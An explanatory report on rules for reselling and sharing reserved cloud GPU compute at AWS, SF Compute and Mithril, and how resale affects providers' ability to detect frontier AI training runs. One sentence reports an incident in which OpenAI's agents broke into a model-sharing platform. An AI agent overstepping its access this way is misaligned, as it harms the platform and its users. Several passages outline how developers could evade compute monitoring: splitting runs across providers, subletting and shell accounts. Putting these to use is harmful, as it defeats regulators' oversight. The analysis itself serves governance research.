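# Rules on Reselling and Sharing Reserved Cloud Compute, and What They Mean for Oversight of Large AI Training Runs

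## How reserved compute is sold and how training runs are monitored

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar specialised chips, housed by the thousand in data centres. Many AI companies rent at least part of their compute from providers such as Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud or CoreWeave. They usually do so through infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the provider supplies machines, storage and networking, and the customer runs its own software on them. Large blocks of recent chips are scarce, so customers often commit to them months ahead. A customer whose plans then change may want to resell or share machines it is still paying for but does not need.

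Reselling a small block of reserved compute is an ordinary commercial matter. It becomes a public policy issue when the block is large enough to train a frontier model, meaning one near the limit of current capability. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have attached duties to such models, which they identify partly by the amount of computation used in training. A compute provider is well placed to notice a training run of that size because it meters the machines. But it knows only its own customer, and after a resale a different company may be running the workload.

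### What the customer pays for

On-demand customers start a machine when one is free, pay for the time they use and stop when they like, but the provider doesn't guarantee that a machine will be available later. Spot customers rent spare machines of the same kinds at a discount, and the provider can take them back, often with only minutes of notice. Spot machines suit jobs that can stop and resume, but they suit large training runs poorly because thousands of chips work in step and losing a few machines can halt the rest.

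A customer who reserves capacity pays for specified machines over a fixed period, whether or not they are used, and the provider guarantees that they will be available. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), providers bill for on-demand machines in units of seconds to hours and for reserved machines in units of days to months. The paper also notes that, with 2024 technology, training a large model required chips in the same physical place. A buyer planning a large run therefore wants a single block of chips on one fast network, and normally reserves capacity to be sure of getting it.

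Reserved capacity guarantees a customer access to machines, while a commitment discount only lowers their price. Suppose a company promises to spend $1 million a month with a provider for a year in return for lower prices. The discount applies to whatever machines the company manages to start. If the provider has run out of H100s (the Nvidia chip used as the standard unit in much of this field), the company keeps its discount but gets no H100s. Some contracts include both a discount and a guarantee, but a customer can have either alone.

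This difference also matters for resale. Someone who takes over reserved capacity gets machines for a time and can train a model on them, while someone who takes over a commitment discount gets only a lower price and still has to obtain machines from the provider in the usual way. However, a reseller may pool several companies under one billing account so that they share its discount, and the provider may then not know which companies are behind the account, even though no reservation has changed hands.

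### Transfer, sublet and venue resale

A company might reserve 4,000 H100s for a year and find after five months that it needs only 750, leaving 3,250 to spare.

A company with spare reserved capacity could transfer it to a buyer, who then signs the provider's terms, receives its bills and becomes the customer of record. The provider can run its usual identity and credit checks on the buyer and link the usage data it collects to the right customer. The original company is no longer involved and knows little beyond whom it sold to. A transfer keeps the end user visible to the provider as long as the buyer is the end user. If the buyer is a dealer, the provider's customer is still an intermediary.

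In a sublet, the original company keeps the contract and pays the bill, but gives somebody else the credentials to use 3,250 of its machines. The provider's records still show one customer with 4,000 chips. Only the original company knows who the end user is. It can meter each job if it runs the cluster's scheduling software, but if it hands over bare machines, it may know only the user's name and payment. The provider might notice hints, such as logins from unfamiliar network addresses, but these can have innocent explanations.

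Venue resale goes through a marketplace that matches buyers with sellers and controls access to the machines. The buyer is the venue's customer. The data centre's customer of record may be the venue or still be the original company, depending on the venue's contracts. Either way, the venue is the party that can see the end user, because it opens the account and issues the login. If a buyer assembles a large block from many small purchases, all on the same venue and under the same name, the venue can see that too, whereas a provider dealing with scattered sublets cannot.

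A company can combine these forms, for example by buying through a venue and then subletting what it bought. Each sublet adds a party that appears only in its immediate seller's records.

### The arithmetic of a training run

The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP. It follows from four quantities:

**training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time**

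Peak speed is the number of operations a chip could perform each second if it never waited. Utilisation is the share of that peak the chip achieves in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

An H100 has a peak of 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in training. At 40% utilisation, one chip running for one hour (a GPU-hour) performs

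989 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 3,600 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

A run of 10²⁵ FLOP therefore takes about 7 million GPU-hours. About 3,250 chips, the surplus of the company in the example above, would finish it in 90 days (2,160 hours). A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million GPU-hours, or 32,500 chips for 90 days. At an illustrative price of $2 per GPU-hour, the smaller run costs $14 million and the larger one $140 million.

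The result depends on the assumptions. Heim and colleagues estimated that a 10²⁶-operation run would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. By the formula, those chips would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. About 38,000 would be enough, so the example overstates the hardware needed. An H100's peak speed roughly doubles in an 8-bit format, so the same chips could perform about twice as many operations in 90 days, and the invoice would be identical. Newer chips with twice the peak speed would also halve the number of chips to look for.

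### What a provider can learn without reading content

To bill a customer, a provider must know three of the four terms in the formula: which chips the customer had, how many and for how long. Heim and colleagues call estimating a customer's total compute "compute accounting" and distinguish two methods. The theoretical method combines the billing data with an assumed utilisation. The empirical method uses hardware readings, such as chip counters, traffic between machines or power draw.

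A total of this kind gives an upper limit on how much computing a customer could have done. The 3,250 chips in the example could perform at most about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days at their 16-bit peak. The customer may have used them for one training run, fifty small experiments or answering users' questions with a finished model. Telling these uses apart, a task called "workload classification", requires more information than an invoice provides. The table summarizes what Heim and colleagues gathered from providers' privacy policies and from interviews.

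| Data | What a provider can infer | How easily a customer can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Name, billing address, payment card, network addresses | Who holds the account | Easily, for much of it |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | The most compute the customer could have used | Hardly at all |
| Power draw, traffic between machines | Whether the chips worked on one job, and roughly what kind | By altering the workload, probably at a cost in speed |
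| Activity of chips and memory inside each machine (only some providers collect this) | A closer count of operations | By altering the workload, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, training data, settings | Which model, trained on what | Providers do not normally see these |

Heim and colleagues expected large-scale training in 2024 to be recognisable because tens of thousands of chips would run at a fairly constant rate and exchange data in regular patterns, while little traffic would pass between the cluster and the internet. The six commercial providers they interviewed between October 2023 and February 2024 often already collected data on this activity to tune their services. Academic tests are somewhat encouraging. Classifiers trained on a public set of more than 3,000 workloads from an MIT computing cluster reached 95% accuracy at telling AI workloads apart across ten model designs.

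That figure is not a reliable estimate for a commercial cloud. Researchers ran most of the test workloads themselves, on few types of hardware, and nobody tried to evade detection. Even an error rate of 5% may be too high if each false alarm means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Since the paper appeared, reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, has also become a larger part of training. Much of that work consists of generating text or code, which from outside can look like serving a finished model to users. Heim and colleagues judged classification likely to be feasible for large-scale pre-training (the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text) and for inference (running a finished model), but made no such claim for a mixture of the two.

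A customer can also split a run across providers. Suppose it trains a model for 30 days on 3,250 chips at one provider, saves the partly trained model, and continues for 30 days at a second provider and 30 at a third. Each provider counts about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the run's total. Heim and colleagues propose that providers record the rate of computation as well as the number of operations. Each provider would then see about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, enough to reach 10²⁵ within 90 days, and could flag the customer on that basis. Heim and colleagues also want providers to report in a standard format so that someone can add their counts together.

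Both remedies assume that the three accounts can be traced to one company. If the customer sublets its three blocks from three different sellers, each provider has an accurate record of the machines but lists them under the seller's name. The resale doesn't affect the hardware readings, but it makes the first row of the table, always the weakest, wrong.

### Four roles for the compute provider

Most discussion of cloud providers' role in overseeing AI now follows a scheme that originated in *Governing Through the Cloud*, which builds on earlier proposals, including a 2023 paper by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim on identity checks for large compute customers. The scheme is modeled on banking, where banks verify their customers' identities, keep records and report suspicious transactions, so the state can monitor many people through a smaller number of institutions. Providers able to host frontier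 training are far fewer than banks, which should make this kind of oversight easier.

Heim and colleagues give a provider four roles. As a securer, it protects models and data from theft with guards, locks and network access controls. As a record keeper, it retains data on who used how much compute, so that investigators can trace a model after an incident. As a verifier, it confirms a customer's identity or compares a customer's declaration ("we are training several small models") with what the machines appear to be doing. As an enforcer, it acts on the results of these checks, for instance by refusing a very large block of compute to a developer that cannot show it has notified the government, or by cutting off one that has broken the rules.

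Some of these roles are much harder for providers than others. Keeping records and closing accounts require nothing new. Verifying details, such as which data went into a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, would require reading the customer's code and data, which providers promise not to do. "Confidential computing", in which the chip confirms a stated fact without revealing anything else, might eventually make such checks possible without that access, but as of 2024 nobody had fully proven it in commercial use. The security most providers offered at that time would probably stop opportunistic thieves but not a hostile state.

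The paper's case study was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. The order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and owners of very large clusters to disclose those clusters. It also led the Commerce Department to propose a rule in 2024 on identifying foreign cloud customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The remote-access rule that the US government issued in November 2026 regulates clouds through export controls, with thresholds based on chip performance. Advocates of international agreements to slow AI development have relied heavily on monitored compute. One proposal, Plan A, would have developers publish their algorithmic advances, on the reasoning that every cluster large enough to exploit them would be monitored.

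California may eventually need something similar. The state government's recommendations of late 2026 included legal authority to cap the computing power a company may devote to having AI systems do AI research. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* describes and supports the recommendations. They are not law, and the legislature that will consider them returns on 7 December. Such a cap would require someone to measure compute by purpose. This combines compute accounting with workload classification, and is a harder case of both than any in the 2024 paper.

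### Who must report large runs today

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold the European Commission can change without new legislation. The model's "provider" must notify the Commission within two weeks of exceeding the threshold, or of learning that it will, and must then test the model, manage its risks and report serious incidents. "Provider" means the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market. The company that rented out the chips has no part in the notification.

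California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, sets a threshold ten times higher. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. According to La Nación's *Respaldada por Anthropic*, its main provisions took effect on 1 January 2026, with extra duties for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Those companies must publish a safety framework every year. Developers must also publish a report before releasing a frontier model, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if danger is imminent. None of these rules requires developers to give notice when a training run begins. A developer could train a covered model for months, and the first public disclosure under SB 53 might be the release report.

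*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) notes that New York and Illinois have already used SB 53 as a model. It describes the law's method as trusting developers to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check the claims. California has turned to auditors for the checking, with two further laws that set up a framework for independent audits and a state registry of AI auditors (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). Cloud providers have no role in that arrangement, though SB 1047, the bill Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required operators of large clusters to identify customers buying enough compute to train a covered model.

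Both laws put the reporting duty on the developer and rely on it to count its own computing operations. The advantage is that a company training on sublet chips owes the same report as one that rents directly. But if the company doesn't report, neither law requires a provider to notice.

The compute thresholds are now in doubt. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Developers usually keep such figures secret. The count includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification from another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). It is therefore close to the count that SB 53 prescribes, and by that count most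 of the year's Claude models fall below California's threshold. Anthropic remains subject to the law as long as one of its models exceeds the threshold, but the duties that attach to each frontier model do not apply to the models below it.

This undercuts what used to be the best argument for a high threshold. In October 2024, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended thresholds as an easy first filter for choosing which models to test while leaving small companies alone. The most capable language models had consistently been the ones with the most training compute, so a regulator could draw the line just above the existing generation, test whatever crossed it, and raise the line if it found nothing dangerous. There is still a case for some filter, but the expectation that the line would move up now looks doubtful, because better algorithms have let developers reach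 the frontier with less compute. Heim and colleagues had warned that the threshold would need constant re-evaluation for this reason.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOPs for the models of large developers, according to McCandlish's remarks in IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. He said the company had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it backed SB 53. He also said that, because the rules relied only on the higher figure, they had not covered the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models. He expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do, though it has no access to their figures.

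David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a cutoff of 10²⁵ FLOPs would impose costs on smaller developers and so favour the richest laboratories. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he puts leading models at roughly 10²⁷, a hundred times the proposed cutoff. He spoke on 30 November, four days before Kaplan's disclosure, and his figure is more than ten times too high for most of Anthropic's models. His concern about small companies is more justified, though a revenue test like California's would address most of it.

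People disagree about what the disclosure means for monitoring compute from outside. backslashN called it really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute, because clusters too small to be monitored may already be large enough for dangerous work. Vladimir Nesov replied in the same thread that this depended on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. He guessed that Anthropic's largest models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that recent algorithmic gains had cut the compute needed by a factor of three, so matching those models would still take 10²⁶. Nesov was guessing from outside the company, and Anthropic has not published the figures on which the disagreement depends.

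On either view, smaller blocks of chips are now worth watching. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes 32,500 H100s over 90 days, and very few customers hold that many. A run of 10²⁵ operations takes 3,250 over the same period, which a single company might have left over from its own reservation and sublet in a single deal.

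## Amazon's limits on reselling reserved capacity

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, forbids most resale by contract. In its standard Customer Agreement, AWS (2026) bars customers from reselling its services, from selling their login credentials and from transferring the agreement to anyone else without its consent. Separate Service Terms, which take precedence over the agreement, allow or forbid resale product by product. AWS has tightened these rules three times since the start of 2024. The first two changes mostly concerned discounts, and only the third, in July 2026, concerned guaranteed machines.

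### A marketplace for unwanted discounts

AWS sells two kinds of long-term commitment, each lasting one or three years. A Reserved Instance commits the customer to a type of rented machine (an "instance") in a particular region. A Savings Plan commits the customer to a level of hourly spending, with more freedom over which machines to run. Despite its name, a Reserved Instance mainly provides a lower price. Only a Reserved Instance tied to one zone within a region also guarantees that the machine will be available.

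Savings Plans are nontransferable, but customers have been able to sell Reserved Instances on Amazon's Reserved Instance Marketplace since 2012. The seller sets an upfront price for the remaining months. AWS matches the cheapest listing with a buyer, collects the money and moves the Reserved Instance to the buyer's account. Under its Service Terms, AWS (2026) keeps both parties' names and addresses, so it knows who took over the commitment.

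The marketplace suits small sellers. AWS's *Sell Reserved Instances for Amazon EC2 in the Reserved Instance Marketplace* sets a fee of 12% of the upfront price and caps each account's lifetime sales at $50,000. At an illustrative $2 per GPU-hour, $50,000 pays for 25,000 GPU-hours, which 3,250 H100s would use in less than eight hours. The cap appears to count only the upfront price, and the buyer takes over any hourly fees, so a seller could transfer more capacity by setting a very low upfront price. However, the Service Terms forbid buying Reserved Instances to resell them, which rules out dealers.

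In January 2024, AWS stopped its largest customers from selling on the marketplace. nOps, a company that sells tools for managing cloud commitments, reproduced an email in which AWS warned customers that from 15 January it might block all sales of Reserved Instances bought at a volume discount. These customers typically spend more than $1 million a year with AWS, and many had preferred Reserved Instances to Savings Plans because they could sell them if their needs changed. Khorram, who runs another cloud-savings company, pointed out that the Service Terms already banned the resale of discounted Reserved Instances, but AWS had not been enforcing the ban. AWS probably wanted to stop customers from buying at a private discount and then undercutting its public prices.

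### How resellers pooled discounts

Resellers had another way to move commitments between companies, which required no sale at all. It relied on consolidated billing, a feature that lets a business with many accounts pay a single bill. It worked as follows:

1. The reseller opened a management account, and its customers joined their own accounts to it. AWS calls such a group an organization, even if the members are unrelated companies.
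2. The reseller bought Reserved Instances and Savings Plans in the management account, where it ran few machines or none.
3. AWS applied the discount to matching machines elsewhere in the group. AWS's *How is the pricing benefit of a Reserved Instance (RI) applied* explains that the purchasing account comes first and that any unused discount goes to the other accounts.
4. AWS billed the reseller for everything. The reseller then billed each customer at a rate somewhere between the committed price and the on-demand price, and kept the difference.

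Suppose a machine costs $1.00 an hour on demand, or $0.60 an hour under a one-year commitment that charges the buyer for every hour, used or not. A retailer needs 50 machines for 12 hours each day, and a film studio needs 50 for 12 hours each night. Each would pay $600 a day on demand. Neither would commit alone, because 50 committed machines cost $720 a day. A reseller serving both can commit to 50 machines and apply the discount to the retailer's use by day and the studio's by night. If it charges them $0.75 an hour, each pays $450 a day and saves 25%. The reseller collects $900 a day, pays AWS $720 and keeps $180.

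The reseller also carries the risk of losing a customer. If the studio left after six months, the reseller would collect $450 a day while still owing $720 a day. After earning about $33,000 in the first half of the year, it would lose about $49,000 in the second.

Some resellers did this for hundreds or thousands of companies at once, according to *AWS Savings Plan and Reserved Instance Policy Changes for Resellers* by Schaechter, a former AWS product manager who co-founded the cloud-cost company Vantage. Schaechter thought the spending involved could total hundreds of millions or billions of dollars a year.

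Unlike a resale of capacity, pooling left the workloads where they were. The retailer ran the same software in the same account before and after joining the group, and the studio never had access to the retailer's machines.

### The June 2025 rule

In November 2024 AWS told its partners that, from 1 June 2025, Reserved Instances and Savings Plans could serve only one end customer. Flexera's *MSPs and AWS's policy change* explains that a reseller's management account may buy commitments for one customer and its affiliates. If several customers share that account, the reseller must switch off discount sharing between them. A cloud-cost executive told CIO Dive that resellers can still buy a commitment for a customer, but it has to be in the customer's name and appear on the customer's bill.

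In the letter to partners, which AWSInsider's *Firms Seize on AWS Policy Change Disrupting Cloud FinOps* printed in full, AWS justified the rule by saying that the discounts were meant for one customer's "long-term steady state AWS usage" and that this allowed it to offer the lowest possible prices. The argument is weaker than it sounds, because the retailer and the studio in the example above together keep 50 machines busy around the clock, which is perfectly steady usage. If both bought on demand, AWS could serve them with the same 50 machines and collect $1,200 a day instead of $720. The rule therefore determines who profits from combining customers with different schedules. AWS is entitled to want that profit, but its costs don't obviously depend on who gets it.

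Schaechter mainly objected that resellers would have to keep paying for commitments they could no longer use. In the example, the reseller would still owe $720 a day while its two customers went back to paying $1,200 on demand, so AWS would collect $1,920 a day for machines that had earned it $720. He expected some resellers to become insolvent unless AWS helped them reassign commitments. He also suspected that AWS disliked resellers' bargaining power, since one with enough customers could demand bigger discounts or threaten to move them all to another cloud. AWS gave about six months' notice, which was long enough for some one-year commitments to expire but not for most three-year ones.

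Schaechter's company and most of the companies AWSInsider quoted compete with the pooled resellers, and several of these competitors used the change to advertise. A specialist replying to Schaechter said most resellers had already been moving away from shared accounts.

Buyers stood to lose flexibility, as Ed Barrow, chief executive of the cloud-finance company Cloud Capital, complained in an article that GIXtools reposted as *AWS clamping down on cloud capacity swapping*. He was less sympathetic to them when he spoke to AWSInsider, calling it a broken model for businesses to sign long commitments and then rely on an industry that helps them escape. His colleague Spencer Pingry told CIO Dive that customers would at least see what discount they were getting. That is a real gain, but the retailer in the example would lose its 25% saving at the same time.

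Google Cloud already had a similar rule. AWSInsider reported that in 2025 its committed-use discounts could cover several projects under one billing account, but a reseller could not buy them centrally and spread them across unrelated customers. Microsoft likewise limited sharing to a single customer's "tenant", its term for an organisation's account. Resellers therefore could not keep pooling discounts across customers by moving to either of Amazon's two main rivals.

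### Reselling and sharing the machines themselves

AWS sells guaranteed access to machines through two further products. A Capacity Block is a set of GPU machines on a fast network. The customer books it up to eight weeks ahead and pays in advance. Blocks contain 1 to 64 machines and last up to six months (AWS, 2026). An On-Demand Capacity Reservation holds machines for a customer, starting immediately or on an agreed future date. The table compares all four products.

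| Product | What the customer holds | Resale | Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings Plan | A discount | Banned | One end customer and its affiliates |
| Standard Reserved Instance | A discount, with guaranteed machines if tied to one zone | Only on Amazon's marketplace | One end customer and its affiliates |
| Capacity Block | Guaranteed GPU machines for a fixed period | Banned | Accounts in the same AWS organization |
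| On-Demand Capacity Reservation | Guaranteed machines | Expressly banned since July 2026 | Accounts inside or outside the organization |

The Service Terms of AWS (2025) have banned customers from reselling Capacity Blocks since at least August 2025. Customers can't cancel a block or get a refund, and they may not ask a third party to buy one for them, which AWS calls "proxy purchasing". If AWS suspects resale, it can refuse or cancel the purchase.

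Since February 2026, however, customers have been able to share a block with other accounts in their organization. According to AWS's *Share Capacity Blocks*, the owner pays for the block, and the other accounts launch and manage their own machines in it. The owner can see which accounts are using the block and how many machines each is running. An account that receives shared capacity cannot share it again.

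Limiting sharing to accounts in the same AWS organization is less restrictive than it looks, because a reseller's organization can contain the accounts of many unrelated customers. The June 2025 rule stopped resellers from sharing discounts this way, but it covers only Reserved Instances and Savings Plans. The software would not stop a reseller from buying a Capacity Block and charging its customers to use it, though this might violate the separate ban on resale.

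A further limit restricts how much one organization can gather. According to AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML*, all its accounts together may hold no more than 256 machines in Capacity Blocks on any date. Amazon's large H100 machine has eight chips, so the limit comes to 2,048 H100s. Over six months, or 4,380 hours, at 40% utilisation, they could perform

2,048 × 4,380 × 1.4 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

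That is just above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, if the customer could get four separate blocks of 64 machines to work on one training run. Newer chips would exceed it more easily.

On 17 July 2026, AWS added a rule that On-Demand Capacity Reservations "cannot be resold to another party", according to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to companies' terms. The Customer Agreement already prohibited reselling AWS services in general, but no resale clause had covered these reservations specifically. If AWS suspects a customer of reselling a reservation, it may cancel the reservation or shut down the machines running in it.

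According to AWS's *Shared Capacity Reservations*, the owner of these reservations can share them with specific accounts outside its organization. By default, the outside company pays AWS for the machines it runs, and the owner pays for any that sit idle. The July clause bans resale but does not mention sharing, so a company can apparently still share machines with a partner without charging the partner.

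A company with 3,250 spare H100s has few other options on AWS. It can use the machines within its own group of companies, or it may be able to cancel the reservation, sometimes for a charge, if it has not yet begun. *Amazon EC2 Future-dated Capacity Reservations Now Supports Cancellation* (2026) introduced the cancellation option in June, five weeks before the resale ban. AWS also lets one company assign a whole account to another under set conditions, but this seems better suited to a merger than to the sale of a spare block.

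### What the limits do for oversight

AWS wrote these rules to protect its prices, so any help they give to someone monitoring training runs is incidental. The June 2025 rule ties each commitment and its discount to one named customer, but an overseer doesn't need to track discounts. A reseller may still keep many customers under one management account as long as their discounts stay separate.

AWS learns more about end customers through its authorised reseller programmes. Under the distribution terms of AWS (2021), a reseller's customer can use an account in its own name or in the name of a distributor, the wholesaler that supplies the reseller. In both cases, the distributor must send AWS a monthly report giving the end customer's company name, email domain and location for each account. The AWS (2024) guide for resellers' customers shows that both types of account still existed in November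 2024. AWS therefore receives the end customer's name even when the account is in the distributor's name, but it relies on intermediaries to report that name correctly. AWS is still encouraging this kind of resale. Vora announced stronger incentives for partners in *Updates to AWS Channel Partner Programs to Drive Growth in 2026*.

None of this information routinely goes to a regulator. AWS promises customers that it will not disclose their content to a government unless the law or a binding order requires it. Account details fall under a separate privacy notice, so an investigator with legal authority could probably obtain a customer's name and usage records, but would first have to know which customer to ask about.

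A private ban is also easy to change or waive. AWS can amend its standard terms by posting a new version, and it can approve the resale of a discounted Reserved Instance. Large customers, which are the most likely to hold enough chips for a frontier training run, often negotiate their own contracts. So the public terms are a poor guide to what a leading AI company may do with its spare capacity.

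The resale ban may even make some users harder for AWS to identify. Suppose the company with 3,250 spare H100s holds them in an On-Demand Capacity Reservation. It could share the reservation with a buyer's own AWS account, and AWS would then know which customer was running the machines, but taking payment for this now breaches the contract. A company determined to sell could disguise the payment or run the buyer's work inside its own account. Both are also breaches, but the second leaves AWS with less evidence because AWS would see only the original customer.

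It is also unclear what counts as "resale". The Customer Agreement allows customers to have end users of their own and holds them responsible for what those users do. A company can plainly sell a finished AI product that runs on AWS and plainly can't sell access to bare machines, but the rules are less clear about a company that trains models to order on its reserved machines. Its client might choose the data, design the model and take the trained model away without appearing in Amazon's records.

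## SF Compute and the planned compute futures

SF Compute (San Francisco Compute) runs an online marketplace for GPU time. Customers can reserve machines for a later date and sell any hours they don't need. AWS bans the resale of reserved GPU machines, but SF Compute builds its offer around resale because customers will commit to more time if they expect to be able to sell the surplus.

Financial exchanges hope to add a second kind of market, in which traders buy and sell contracts based on the price of GPU time without necessarily using a GPU. CME Group, which runs several of the largest US futures exchanges, planned to open one in October 2026. A sale on SF Compute changes who is using the machines, which matters to anyone trying to monitor training runs, whereas most compute futures would only change who gains when rental prices rise or fall.

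### Selling part of a reservation

SF Compute keeps a schedule of the nodes (machines with eight GPUs each) that each customer owns. Buying time adds to the schedule and selling subtracts from it. According to SF Compute's *Sell unused compute time*, a customer may sell any part of its schedule, including a few hours in the middle of a longer reservation. Sales go through an order book, a list of open offers to buy and sell, as on a stock exchange.

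A seller specifies the type of machine, the number of nodes, the period and the lowest price it will accept. If a buyer has already bid that much or more, the sale happens at the buyer's price. Otherwise the seller can leave its offer open, and a later buyer pays the seller's price. Buyers can take as little as one node for one minute. The seller can insist on selling everything or nothing, but several buyers may still share what is offered.

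Suppose a company offers ten nodes for five days at a minimum of $20 per node-hour, or $2.50 per GPU-hour. One buyer has already bid $24 per node-hour for six nodes for all five days, which brings in $17,280. A second buyer later takes the other four nodes for the last two days at $20 per node-hour, which adds $3,840. The first three days on those four nodes go unsold.

SF Compute then deducts a platform fee, which combines a fixed amount per node-hour with a percentage of the sale. Both parts can change and can differ between customers. If the fee were 50 cents per node-hour plus 5%, the company above would pay $1,512 and receive $19,608 as credits to its SF Compute balance. After the sale, SF Compute shuts down any of the seller's machines that its remaining hours don't cover, with at least five minutes' notice.

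In September 2026, SF Compute said its customers recover an average of 25% of what they spend. By its own figures, a customer who spends $100,000 gets $25,000 back, which lowers a price of $4.50 per GPU-hour to $3.375. The company calls this saving a "realized discount".

That name overstates the saving, because the calculation divides the remaining cost by all the hours the customer bought, including the ones it sold. At $4.50, $100,000 buys about 22,200 GPU-hours. A customer that resells a quarter of them and recovers the full price has spent $75,000 on the 16,700 hours it keeps, which is still $4.50 an hour. If it resells for less, the hours it keeps cost more than that. Resale still helps a customer that would otherwise leave a quarter of its hours idle, because it would then have paid $6 for each hour it used. A customer that needs all its machines doesn't get this saving.

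### Foundry's version, with a right of recall

Foundry, a cloud start-up whose founders came from Google DeepMind, launched a less binding form of resale in August 2024. Foundry (2024) described a customer that reserves 128 H100s and sets aside 16 as spares. The customer could list those 16 on Foundry's market and earn credits until it recalled them or its reservation ended. Foundry rented out the relisted machines as spot capacity, so their users knew they might lose access.

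The service continues under the name Mithril, though Mithril's *Introducing flexible reservations* still carries Foundry's copyright notice. Customers no longer have to list anything. According to Mithril's *Reserving compute*, each reservation has two credit rates. Customers earn the lower rate when they pause a machine, which they can restart at any time with a delay of up to seven minutes, and the higher rate when they return it permanently. The credits expire after six months, and customers can't transfer them or exchange them for cash.

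The right of recall is expensive. In an example from Mithril's *Flexible Reservations*, a customer reserves eight H100 nodes for four weeks at $2.15 per GPU-hour, for a total of $92,500. Pausing half the nodes every weekend earns back $2,600, less than 3% of the bill.

SF Compute also offers a "callable" reservation, which is close to the reverse. The customer gets machines for a period but must keep them on sale at a price it set in advance. If another customer pays that price, the first customer loses the machines with at most a minute's warning and receives the money less the fee.

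| Arrangement | What the original customer receives | Can it get the machines back? |
|---|---|---|
| SF Compute, ordinary sale | The sale price, less the fee | Only by buying time again |
| SF Compute, callable reservation | Up to 1.5 times its own maximum bid, less the fee | Only by buying time again |
| Mithril, pause | $0.43 per GPU-hour in Mithril's example | Yes, at any time |
| Mithril, return | $1.08 per GPU-hour in Mithril's example | No |

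A developer would struggle to train a large model under Foundry's arrangement, because somebody else can reclaim the machines at a few minutes' notice. Spot machines suit large runs poorly for the same reason. Time bought outright on SF Compute stays with the buyer until it runs out, so an ordinary sale is more useful to both sides, and an overseer has more reason to watch it.

### What SF Compute knows about a buyer

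A sale on SF Compute moves compute time from one customer's account to another's. The buyer starts its own machines under its own login, and the seller has no further role. The buyer may resell the time in the same way. Even if a block of time had five owners before anybody used it, SF Compute would know which account held it at the end, whereas after five successive sublets only the last seller would know who had it.

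This advantage disappears if a buyer sublets its machines outside the marketplace. SF Compute's *Terms of Service* (2025) prohibit customers from reselling the service elsewhere, sharing an account or giving anyone else access. Even a resale on the marketplace requires the company's prior authorisation. SF Compute's selling guide doesn't mention this condition, so perhaps most customers receive the authorisation along with their account.

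It is harder to judge how carefully SF Compute checks identities. New customers complete an application and an onboarding process, and each employee who wants access has to apply separately. In its privacy policy, SF Compute (2025) reserves the right to collect a person's birth date and tax number before granting access. It may ask a business for its tax number and its date and place of formation, and it may also consult sanctions lists. But the policy lists only what SF Compute *may* collect to comply with the law, so it doesn't commit the company to collecting more than the law requires.

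In its terms, SF Compute also disclaims any warranty about its customers' identity. Most contracts of this kind include such a disclaimer, so it doesn't show that the checks are poor. But a regulator shouldn't treat an SF Compute account as a verified identity without first examining how the company verifies people. The policy doesn't mention a company's owners, although its list isn't exhaustive. A new shell company could answer all the listed questions truthfully and still conceal who controls it.

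Customers must declare that they are not on US restricted-party lists or based in embargoed countries such as Iran or North Korea. The clause doesn't name China, but it excludes anyone on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which includes many Chinese companies.

SF Compute's records of machines and hours are much stronger. According to its *Orders*, each order lists the account, the machine type, the number of nodes, the start and end times and every sale that filled it. Compute accounting requires these figures, and SF Compute can add up one buyer's purchases from many sellers. It also logs network addresses. However, it sets no fixed period for keeping personal data, so some of it might be gone if an investigator arrived a year after a customer left.

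A developer would struggle to hide a very large run in a single account. The 7 million GPU-hours needed for 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $32 million at $4.50 each, and SF Compute requires customers to pay in advance or by credit card. It also limits how much compute a customer may hold, although callable reservations don't count towards the limits. A developer could spread its purchases over several accounts in different names, but it would then need machines that can work together on one fast network, which are hard to find through an order book that matches buyers with odd nodes and spare hours.

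SF Compute reserves a broad right to monitor customers' activity and data to enforce its terms or protect the public. This doesn't show that the company tries to distinguish training runs from other work. The routine monitoring described in its *Service Level Agreement* tests whether nodes are up and responding.

The same agreement forbids the data centres that supply the machines from contacting customers directly. A data centre can measure the power draw and network traffic that would help identify a training run, but it may not know who the customer is. SF Compute does know, but it may not have the measurements, so an overseer would need records from both. Neither company has an obvious commercial reason to combine them.

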